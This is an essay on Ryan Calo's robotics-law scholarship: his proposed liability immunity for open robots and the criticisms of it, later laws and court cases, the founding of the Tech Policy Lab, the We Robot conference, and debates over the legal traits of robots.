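If the yard-work program came from the factory and the owner hasn't altered it, the neighbor can sue the maker, but must prove that the robot was defective and that the defect broke the fence. The neighbor can also sue the owner, but must show carelessness, such as leaving the robot unattended. Calo clearly meant to allow the claim against the maker. But an open robot has no set function, so any job it does is a use the owner chose. A maker could therefore argue that the immunity still applies, and a statute would have to rule out that argument.

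When third-party software is involved, the maker is immune, so the neighbor must prove that the owner was careless or that the developer's program was at fault. A warranty disclaimer should not block the neighbor's claim, because the neighbor never agreed to it, but it might block the owner's claim for damage to the robot. If the program is open source, there may be no developer worth suing.

If the owner attaches a cutting arm from another company and the arm swings into the fence, the robot's maker is again immune. The neighbor can sue the owner for installing or using the arm carelessly, and can sue the arm's manufacturer by proving that the arm itself was defective. If the arm was sound but too heavy for this robot, the arm's manufacturer can rely on the component parts doctrine, which protects suppliers of sound parts that end up in a defective whole. The owner may then be the only defendant.

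The hardest case combines a design flaw with third-party software. Suppose the robot's obstacle sensor works poorly in bright sunlight, and the downloaded program drives the robot faster than the factory program would. Neither problem alone would have broken the fence. Calo says a plaintiff should be able to recover if negligent design "entirely" caused the damage, but then describes a presumption against suit that a plaintiff can overcome by showing that the problem was "clearly related to the platform's design." The neighbor loses under the first test and probably wins under the second.

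A footnote compares the immunity to contributory negligence, an old rule that denied any recovery to injured people who were partly at fault. The comparison may be fair to an owner who picked risky software, but it makes no sense for the neighbor, who did nothing wrong.

Under either test, the neighbor would need to investigate sensor records and source code that the maker probably controls. California's usual rule favors plaintiffs more. Once they show that a product's design caused the injury, the maker must prove that the design was not defective. Calo's presumption would reverse that burden in the cases where the cause is hardest to establish.

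### Insurance for the owner

Calo recognized that the immunity could leave victims uncompensated and suggested encouraging or requiring robot owners to carry insurance. The amount of coverage would depend on the robot's mobility, strength and autonomy, and on what the owner planned to do with it. A small entertainment robot might need little or none, while a security robot that patrols a parking lot would need a good deal. Calo admitted that a new program or part could make a robot dangerous after the owner had bought the policy.

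A larger problem is that ordinary liability insurance pays only when the policyholder is legally responsible. An injured neighbor might get nothing if the robot's owner was careful, and an owner injured by the robot would get nothing either. Since Calo expected many early buyers to be elderly or disabled people who needed help at home, owners could easily be the most common victims. Insurance that pays regardless of fault would solve this, but Calo left its design for later.

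### Was liability keeping robots closed?

Calo had little evidence that fear of liability was leading companies to lock down their robots. His article's main example is Sony, which sent a cease-and-desist letter on copyright grounds to a website where owners of its robot dog, AIBO, shared programs. Sony later released programming tools for AIBO, and it stopped making the robot in 2006 to improve its finances. When iRobot noticed that customers were hacking the Roomba, it started selling a programmable version, the Create.

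Price was an obvious alternative explanation. Willow Garage gave research groups eleven PR2 robots worth more than $4 million in total, or over $360,000 each. That price gave households good reason not to buy one, regardless of tort law.

Calo argued that waiting for a test case could have "incalculable costs," because nobody can count the robots that investors decide not to fund. The same is true of almost any new product, so that isn't a reason to give open robots special treatment.

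In *Sophisticated Robots* (2014), the tort scholar Hubbard made a similar objection to liability reform in general, pointing out that elevators and surgical robots had survived lawsuits and that advocates of immunity mostly assumed liability was holding back innovation. If sellers are immune but buyers are not, buyers will count the extra risk as part of the price and demand will fall. If both are immune, victims pay for a technology that benefits other people. Laws that grant near-total immunity usually come with safety regulation and another source of compensation. Calo's insurance proposal would partly meet the need for compensation, but it includes no new safety regulator.

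Hubbard also noted that favoring one approach to building robots would disadvantage the others. This matters because Calo never settled which robots count as open. *Open Robotics* offers the three characteristics as "touchstones" and leaves the exact boundary for future work. It describes Parrot's AR.Drone and iRobot's AVA prototype as running third-party programs but being hard to alter physically. In the later Mashable article, Calo used both as examples of robots whose makers should be immune, including when someone adds a chainsaw to an AVA. If partial openness is enough, a company could add a basic programming interface to an otherwise closed robot and claim immunity.

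### Supporters and alternatives

Adam Thierer, who opposes most technology regulation, found Calo's case "entirely convincing" in Technology Liberation Front's *A Section 230 for the "Makers" Movement* (2016) and wanted similar protection for 3D printing and virtual reality. He worried most that American losers in court usually don't pay the winner's legal costs, which makes weak suits cheap to bring. He also considered the federal vaccine program, which compensates injured people without requiring proof of fault, but doubted that most of these technologies would need anything like it. Determann and Perens shared Calo's concern about manufacturers locking down their products, and warned in *Open Cars* (2017) that carmakers might do so further if courts blamed them indiscriminately for harm that open cars cause.

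In *Crashworthy Code*, Choi (2019) offers a better way to divide responsibility. No amount of testing can guarantee that complex software will never fail, so a court that asks whether the programmer should have prevented a particular failure will struggle to say what reasonable care required. Courts had a comparable problem with cars in the 1960s. They could not expect carmakers to prevent every crash, but began to hold them liable for designs that made crash injuries worse than necessary. Choi would similarly require makers of robots and other physical systems to use known methods of limiting the damage when software fails.

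In the fence case, this would mean asking whether the robot should have stopped on contact, regardless of who wrote the yard-work program. The maker would need to foresee only that some programs would be bad. That answers much of Calo's concern about unpredictable uses without requiring the neighbor to prove that the platform's design was the whole cause. Makers could still be sued, and experts would argue over which precautions were reasonable.

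Margot Kaminski reviewed Choi's article for Jotwell and rejected the Section 230 bargain for physical harm: "Robots may be special, but so are people's limbs." Michael Rustad would go further than Choi and make companies that supply software for driverless cars strictly liable for injuries caused by dangerously defective code. *Liability for Robots I*, the first of two papers on the economics of robot accidents, provides the basis for combining negligence rules with strict liability for manufacturers.

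Casey (2019) argues in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur* that ordinary liability does not need drastic changes, and would instead make it easier for courts to determine fault. If robots keep good records of their commands and movements, proximate cause may be a less serious problem than Calo expected.

### What happened without the immunity

No American legislature seems to have adopted Calo's proposed immunity for open robots. The nearest laws deal with cars. Florida Statutes' *Exemption from liability for manufacturer when third party converts vehicle* (2024), which dates from 2012, exempts the original carmaker from liability for defects that arise when somebody else converts the car to drive itself. Nevada Revised Statutes' *Manufacturer not liable for certain damages* (2015) contains a similar rule from 2013. Michigan Legislature's *Automated motor vehicle; liability of manufacturer* (2013) also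 protects the maker when another person modifies the maker's own self-driving equipment.

All three states let people sue if the defect was in the vehicle from the start. This rule is clearer than Calo's two tests, and it would let the neighbor with the sunlight problem sue the robot's maker even though outside software contributed. Nevada later added protection for developers of driving systems, but Nevada Revised Statutes' *Manufacturer or developer not liable for certain damages* (2020) limits that protection to changes made by an "unauthorized" third party. The maker of an open robot has authorized the changes, so a similar rule for robots would mostly help makers of closed ones.

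Open platforms still did reasonably well, mainly outside the home. Willow Garage closed in 2014, but its Robot Operating System became a standard tool for laboratories and robotics companies. Boston Dynamics sells its four-legged Spot with programming tools and mounts for extra equipment, and the Chinese company Unitree sells programmable humanoids. In 2025 the AI company Hugging Face introduced a small open-source desktop robot for about $300. Most household robots are still vacuum cleaners and other single-purpose machines, much as iRobot's Colin Angle predicted in 2006. Fear of lawsuits may have contributed, but the difficulty of building a useful general-purpose robot at a price families can afford is enough to explain it.

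Courts have meanwhile applied ordinary product liability law to partly automated cars. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash in which a driver using its Autopilot system had looked away to find a dropped phone. Tesla's share, with punitive damages, came to about $243 million. The verdict partly supports Calo's fear of sympathetic plaintiffs and very large awards. But the immunity Calo proposed would not have helped Tesla, because a car that runs its maker's software is a closed product. The jury also divided responsibility between the driver and the company, which Calo's "entirely" test would prevent.

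Traffic enforcement is less settled. *What happens when driverless cars break the law?* (DeGeurin, September 2026) reported that police and states were still working out how to penalize driverless car companies.

The European Union has adopted nearly the opposite of Calo's presumption. A directive due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 treats software as a product. It lets courts presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It also treats a business that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control as a manufacturer, so some responsibility shifts to that business.

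Section 230 has become a less attractive model since 2011. *Rebooting Internet Immunity* (Dickinson, 2021) argued that it gives online companies an unfair advantage over physical businesses, and proposed allowing claims over harm that a company could prevent by redesigning its app rather than by policing what users post. That year a federal appeals court let parents sue Snapchat's maker over a filter that displayed a user's speed, which they said had encouraged their sons to drive dangerously fast. The court treated this as a claim about the company's own design. In December 2025, senators from both parties introduced a bill to repeal Section 230.

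## What carried over to the Tech Policy Lab

The University of Washington opened the Tech Policy Lab on 12 September 2013, about a year after Calo moved to Seattle. Calo founded it with Batya Friedman of the Information School and Tadayoshi Kohno, a computer scientist. Microsoft gave the first $1.7 million, and its general counsel and its head of research took part in the launch.

In its 2013 founding announcement, the Tech Policy Lab promised to give policymakers evidence about how new devices and networks work, and to help engineers learn how their technical choices interact with existing policy. Calo said that policymakers can lack the technical knowledge they need. Friedman said that technology moves ahead while policymakers run to catch up, and that technology and policy should therefore develop together.

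The lab would accept corporate money only as unrestricted gifts, with no promised results. This keeps a donor from dictating findings, though a lab that hopes for a second gift may still be careful not to displease the donor. The first research topics were online privacy, piracy, big data, access to public records and wearable technology, and Microsoft had a stake in most of them.

### Friedman, Kohno and three hackable robots

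Friedman contributed value sensitive design, an approach she and her colleagues had been developing since the 1990s. Designers who use it consider which human values a technology will affect, both at the start and as they build. They also consider people who never use the product, such as a visitor filmed by someone else's robot.

Kohno brought expertise in computer security, where researchers often attack a product to learn how it fails. The title of the University of Washington's *Launching the Companion "Tech Policy Lab"* (2013) indicates that the university's security researchers treated the new lab as a companion to their own.

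Kohno and four co-authors had already attacked household robots in *A Spotlight on Security and Privacy Risks with Future Household Robots* (Denning, Matuszek and colleagues, 2009), which tested three models on sale to the public in 2008. The Rovio, which cost $350, streamed video and sound to anyone who could reach its network address, even if the owner had set a password. The Spykee, a toy for children, encrypted its remote sessions but did not check who was at the other end. An attacker who got between the robot and a parent's computer could impersonate each to the other, collect the login details and watch the video.

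The third robot, the RoboSapien V2, had working hands. The researchers got it to pick up a set of keys, but it could not light a match or open a door. Denning and colleagues conceded that a properly secured home network would have stopped most of these attacks, but they doubted that many households had one.

Calo knew this work before leaving Stanford. The introduction to *Open Robotics* cites it in three consecutive footnotes, once for the point that a robot's moving parts determine how it can physically assist an attacker. This is the clearest early link between two of the Lab's founders. But it shows research from Seattle influencing an article written at Stanford, so it is not evidence that Stanford shaped the Lab.

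### We Robot

The robotics law conference We Robot also began before Calo moved. net.wars' *A short history of We Robot, 2026 edition* (2026) names three founders: Michael Froomkin of the University of Miami, Ian Kerr, a Canadian law professor, and Calo. University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot* credits only Froomkin, its own professor, who chaired the first program. The first conference took place in Miami on 21 and 22 April 2012, while Calo was still at Stanford, so planning probably started in 2011.

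The founders wanted lawyers and engineers to discuss conflicts over robots before those conflicts reached the courts. The schedule in University of Miami School of Law's *We Robot 2012* (2012) mixed the two professions. The first paper, "How Should the Law Think About Robots?", was by a law professor, Neil Richards, and a roboticist, William Smart, with another law professor, Annemarie Bridy, as discussant. A speaker from Liquid Robotics, which makes ocean-going robots, then had a session of the same length, an hour and a quarter. The next paper, on automated law enforcement, had five authors, including West Point engineering faculty and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog.

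In *We Robot 2012 Conference at UM Plans for Violent Machine Uprising* (2012), Froomkin told the Miami New Times that robotics was where the internet had been 25 years earlier, except that robots can hurt people. *Open Robotics* has a similar premise. The founders evidently shared it by 2012, and it would be hard to call it a purely Stanford idea.

The conference went to Stanford in 2013, back to Miami in 2014 and to the University of Washington in 2015, according to the University of Miami School of Law. Calo wrote in 2015 that it drew nearly as many roboticists as lawyers.

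### Liability and privacy under new names

At the 2014 meeting, Calo presented the paper that ties the Stanford arguments together. Robohub's *WeRobot2014 Conference and the Diffusion of Robots into Society* (2014) reported that the draft named three distinctive features of robots: embodiment, emergence and "social meaning." The final version, *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015), changed "social meaning" to "social valence." Its abstract describes the article as "the first" to examine what robotics means for cyberlaw, while the University of Washington's *Robotics and the law* (2015) more cautiously described it as "among the first."

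The method is to ask what distinguishes a new technology from its predecessors and which legal assumptions that difference upsets. For the internet, Calo's answer was connection, collaboration and control. The internet made it easy for distant strangers to connect, for example, which made courts reconsider when a state may hear a case against someone who has never been there.

Embodiment means robots can act physically on the world. Here Calo repeats much of the liability argument from *Open Robotics* and adds a comparison with bullets, which also do harm at a distance but aren't programmed. Two physically identical robots can behave quite differently because of a small difference in their code.

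The article also takes an example from the law professor Nora Engstrom, in which someone 3D-prints a toothbrush at home and it cuts their gums. Strict product liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, applies to commercial sellers, and there may not be one. The company that designed the file is commercial, but courts generally don't treat information as a product, so the injured person could be left without a strict liability claim.

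The article does not renew the call for immunity. Calo now thought Congress would be "hard pressed to immunize manufacturers of robotic platforms," because robots can cause physical harm and the free speech case for Section 230 hardly applies to them. These are the main objections to the 2011 proposal. The article still cites *Open Robotics* for the claim that robotics needs openness as much as the internet did, but it offers no alternative to immunity for achieving that openness.

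Social valence is the tendency to treat robots as social beings. Calo cites the Stanford privacy papers for the idea that a robot can make people feel watched at home, and for the strong public reaction to drones. He also uses largely the same evidence. In a footnote, he relies on the coffee-room experiment with pictures of eyes and notes that the effect was as strong in week nine as in week two.

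But the article also applies the idea beyond privacy. Patients are more likely to sue doctors they have barely met, so Calo wondered whether hospitals would start introducing patients to the surgical robot. A manufacturer might insist that staff not give the robot a name or gender, so that patients would not think of it as someone to blame.

Another example concerns rescuers. American courts let people recover damages if they are hurt saving a person from danger that someone else created, but not if they are saving property, which legally includes pets. Calo asked whether the rule should change for people who, like the soldiers Anderson had described, form "deep and predictable attachments" to machines. But people form such attachments to cats too, and a New York court refused damages to someone hurt fetching a cat from a roof. Any argument for compensating people who rescue robots applies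 at least as well to people who rescue cats.

Calo concluded that the law may need a category between person and object. A court could then, for instance, treat a robot as more like a person when calculating damages and as a thing when interpreting the law of the sea.

### Where emergence came from

Calo used "emergence" to mean useful behavior that nobody could have predicted. Gillette, for example, reportedly fed design parameters into a program called the Creativity Machine and got a patentable toothbrush. Calo preferred the word to "autonomy," which implies that a machine decides or intends things.

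This is difficult for law because blame usually depends on what somebody intended or could have foreseen. The artist Darius Kazemi made a program that bought random items on Amazon. If it had ordered something illegal where Kazemi lived, many criminal statutes would not have applied, because Kazemi had not intended the purchase. Calo suggested that legislators might create a minor offense for deploying a machine that can cause a particular harm and then does. In tort, courts might have to rely less on foreseeability and more on managing risk, as financial and environmental regulators do.

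The footnotes to this discussion cite none of Calo's earlier work. In *Open Robotics*, Calo had set aside legal responsibility for autonomous agents. The unpredictability in that article came from owners with odd ideas and outside programmers whom the manufacturer had never met, whereas in the 2015 article it comes from the machine. Calo credits the concept of emergence to the writer Steven Johnson, whose 2001 book *Emergence* describes how ants that follow simple rules produce complicated colonies.

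The article's legal questions came from several sources. Copyright scholars had asked since the 1980s who owns work that a computer generates, and Lehman-Wilzig had compared robots to dangerous animals, children and employees in 1981. Calo also cites Kenneth Anderson, from the 2009 Stanford panel, on why armies want machines that adapt. F. Daniel Siciliano, the other organizer of that panel, helped develop some of the article's hypotheticals. The article also reuses his fast food chain example to illustrate a change that would disrupt state taxes without raising any deep legal problem. The Stanford colleagues therefore influenced this part of the article more than the Stanford papers did.

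Jonathan Zittrain's work on the unplanned uses of open computers, which Calo used in both articles, may also be a connection. The idea of machines that surprise everyone by themselves is close to Zittrain's, but Calo never says that one led to the other.

Calo's refusal to discuss conscious machines did carry over from Stanford. In the 2015 article, he explained it with a puzzle, the "Copy or Vote Paradox." A machine convinces everyone that it is self-aware, then claims the right to procreate, which the Supreme Court has called a basic civil right. It procreates by copying itself, and the copies want to vote. Society would have to deny the machine one of the two rights or let it outvote everybody else. Calo took this to show that conscious machines would cause much larger problems than scholars had acknowledged. He then left the subject because little in the literature suggested that AI would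 approach human intelligence in the foreseeable future, a forecast that has held up poorly.

### A commission instead of an immunity

In September 2014 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (Calo, 2014), which proposed a new federal agency. It begins with Toyota drivers who reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves. The federal car safety regulator could not tell whether the software was responsible and had to ask NASA, which found no electronic cause. Calo thought the government should not have to rely on NASA whenever a car seemed to malfunction.

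The example is less clear-cut than Calo presented it. In October 2013 an Oklahoma jury held Toyota liable for a fatal crash after a software expert testified that the throttle code was defective. Expert agencies can disagree with expert witnesses, and it isn't obvious that a robotics commission would have settled the matter.

In Nevada's 2011 driverless car law, legislators defined an autonomous vehicle so broadly that the law would have covered ordinary cars with crash avoidance systems. A few engineers could have caught the mistake quickly, but it became law and the state had to replace the definition.

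The commission would start small, with engineers, lawyers and policy experts in the same office. It would fund basic research and advise other agencies, legislators and, through friend-of-the-court briefs, judges. It would not make rules for roboticists, which Calo called "premature" in an article on the Stanford CIS site.

The immunity that Calo proposed at Stanford would have kept certain injured people from suing, whereas a commission would leave their claims alone and help judges understand the machines. Calo had also become more even-handed about liability. *Open Robotics* was mainly about companies that build too little because they fear lawsuits. The Brookings paper raises that concern again, but adds that people who escape responsibility for their robots may use them more than they should.

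Calo did not withdraw the earlier proposal, however. In the paper, he cites it as evidence that he sympathizes with people who dislike regulation, and he describes product liability as a kind of regulation by courts. Both proposals also rest on the worry that other countries will overtake the United States. Calo disclosed in a footnote that he sat on the advisory committee of a robot app store, a business that depends on robots running third-party software.

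Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* objected that the history of bureaucracies gives little reason to expect such an agency to remain only an adviser. Calo's account supports the objection. One of Calo's models for the commission is the Federal Radio Commission of 1927, which grew into the Federal Communications Commission, and he wrote that the new body could be the "kernel" of an agency that eventually regulates robots "in earnest."

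Congress has not created the commission. The closest thing to it may be the AI center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and evaluates AI models. Calo had conceded that the standards institute could hold this kind of expertise, but he expected that spreading it among existing agencies would work less well over time.

### Do robots have essential traits?

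In response to a draft of the cyberlaw article, the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow doubted that any legal principle could apply to robots without being equally useful for computers. Calo replied in the Brookings paper that the law already treats the two differently, because if a bad app caused a drone to injure someone, the economic loss rule would not block that person's suit.

In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), the constitutional scholar Jack Balkin praised Calo's account of the problems but rejected the idea that a technology has essential qualities. He argued that what seems essential depends on how people use the technology at the time. In 1991 an observer might have said that the internet was essentially anonymous and unaffected by borders, but by 1999 it was clear that governments could control a good deal of it.

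Balkin thought physical injury stood out to lawyers only because courts and Congress had already limited liability for the other harms that computers cause. A flash crash can be catastrophic without physically injuring anyone. Calo more or less concedes this in his reply to Doctorow, which relies on the existing rule about economic loss. If courts had let people sue over lost data, the difference between a robot and a laptop would matter much less.

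Calo leaves some room for Balkin's view in his article. He treats acting on the world as a matter of degree, and would count a projected human figure that can talk to visitors and order them takeout. He ends by acknowledging that he may have "misdiagnosed" the essential qualities. Most of his legal analysis would still hold if he dropped the word "essential," since lawyers have to work with the rules they have.

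Balkin connected emergence with openness, which Calo had kept mostly separate. The more people who can alter a robot's hardware and software, the harder it is to predict what it will do, to find out who caused an accident and to keep hackers out. The openness that Calo wanted to protect in 2011 is therefore one source of the unpredictability that worried him in 2015. Balkin also expected people to be opportunistic, claiming credit when their robot invents something and calling its behavior unforeseeable when it breaks something.

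Balkin replaced social valence with what he called the substitution effect. People let a machine stand in for a person or an animal for some purposes and not for others, much as they use margarine for butter without thinking it is butter. The effect applies to software as well as robots, and Balkin noted that people associate humanity more with speech than with movement. Chatbots have since shown that he was right. Calo already had good reason to agree, because the Stanford privacy papers discussed many talking programs without bodies, including Ms. Dewey and SGT Star.

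### How much of the Lab came from Stanford

The documents clearly show that Calo's own work continued. The later articles cite the Stanford papers, reuse their examples and thank some of the same people, and in 2015 Calo was still an affiliate scholar of CIS. The documents contain much less about the Lab. Its founding announcement does not mention robots, and Microsoft explained the gift by pointing to big data, cross-border cloud computing, and wearable computers that record sound and video.

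Friedman and Kohno also had long-established research programs, and both were interested in robots before they worked with Calo. In 2003 Friedman, the psychologist Peter Kahn and Jennifer Hagman published a study of online forums for owners of Sony's robot dog, AIBO. Members often wrote as if the dog had feelings or intentions, but seldom as if it had moral rights. Kahn's later experiments, also at the University of Washington, are an important source for Calo's account of social valence.

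The Lab's later projects range widely. An undated Lab summary lists attacks on machine learning systems, bias in the data used to train language software, and the use of online advertising to gather intelligence. The report on the Lab's fifth year describes lectures on how AI affects social and economic life. Some work was closer to Calo's earlier interests. In 2017, Emily McReynolds of the Lab and several colleagues studied families with internet-connected talking toys and found that children often did not realize others could hear what they told the toy.

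The way the Lab works could still be evidence of Stanford's influence. Calo argued in 2015 that cyberlaw's most useful legacy was its habit of solving practical problems with people from other fields, and gave Stanford's project on driverless cars as an example. The Lab also works this way, but the similarity doesn't establish that Stanford was the source, and value sensitive design had already been combining technical work with social research for about two decades. It seems safest to say that Stanford shaped what Calo contributed, and that the Lab's agenda owed at least as much to the other founders.

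### The agenda in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the Lab had a fourth co-director, Aylin Caliskan, whom Tech Policy Lab's *Celebrating 10 Years* (2025) lists with the founders. Caliskan is a computer scientist best known for measuring the social biases that language software learns from its training text. A one-page summary from the Tech Policy Lab (2025) lists the focus areas as policy tools, emerging technologies, and how people's technologies are used and by whom, with no separate area for robots.

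Calo's book *Law and Technology: A Methodical Approach* came out in 2025. It addresses the question behind the cyberlaw article, how legal scholars should study a new technology, but doesn't limit it to robots. *Robot Law II*, which Calo edited with Froomkin and Kristen Thomasen, a Canadian law professor, came out the same year. Calo, Froomkin and Kerr had edited the first volume.

We Robot held what its organizers called its first full European edition in Berlin from 23 to 25 April 2026. They now describe its subject as "AI and robotics policy," a sensible change because much of the field now concerns the talking software Balkin wrote about.

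In his recent public statements on AI, Calo has returned to the subject of data. At a Senate hearing in July 2024, he testified that AI lets companies infer intimate facts about people from seemingly harmless information, and he urged Congress to pass a national privacy law. His testimony dealt mostly with information, a focus he had criticized in other privacy scholars' work when he was at Stanford.
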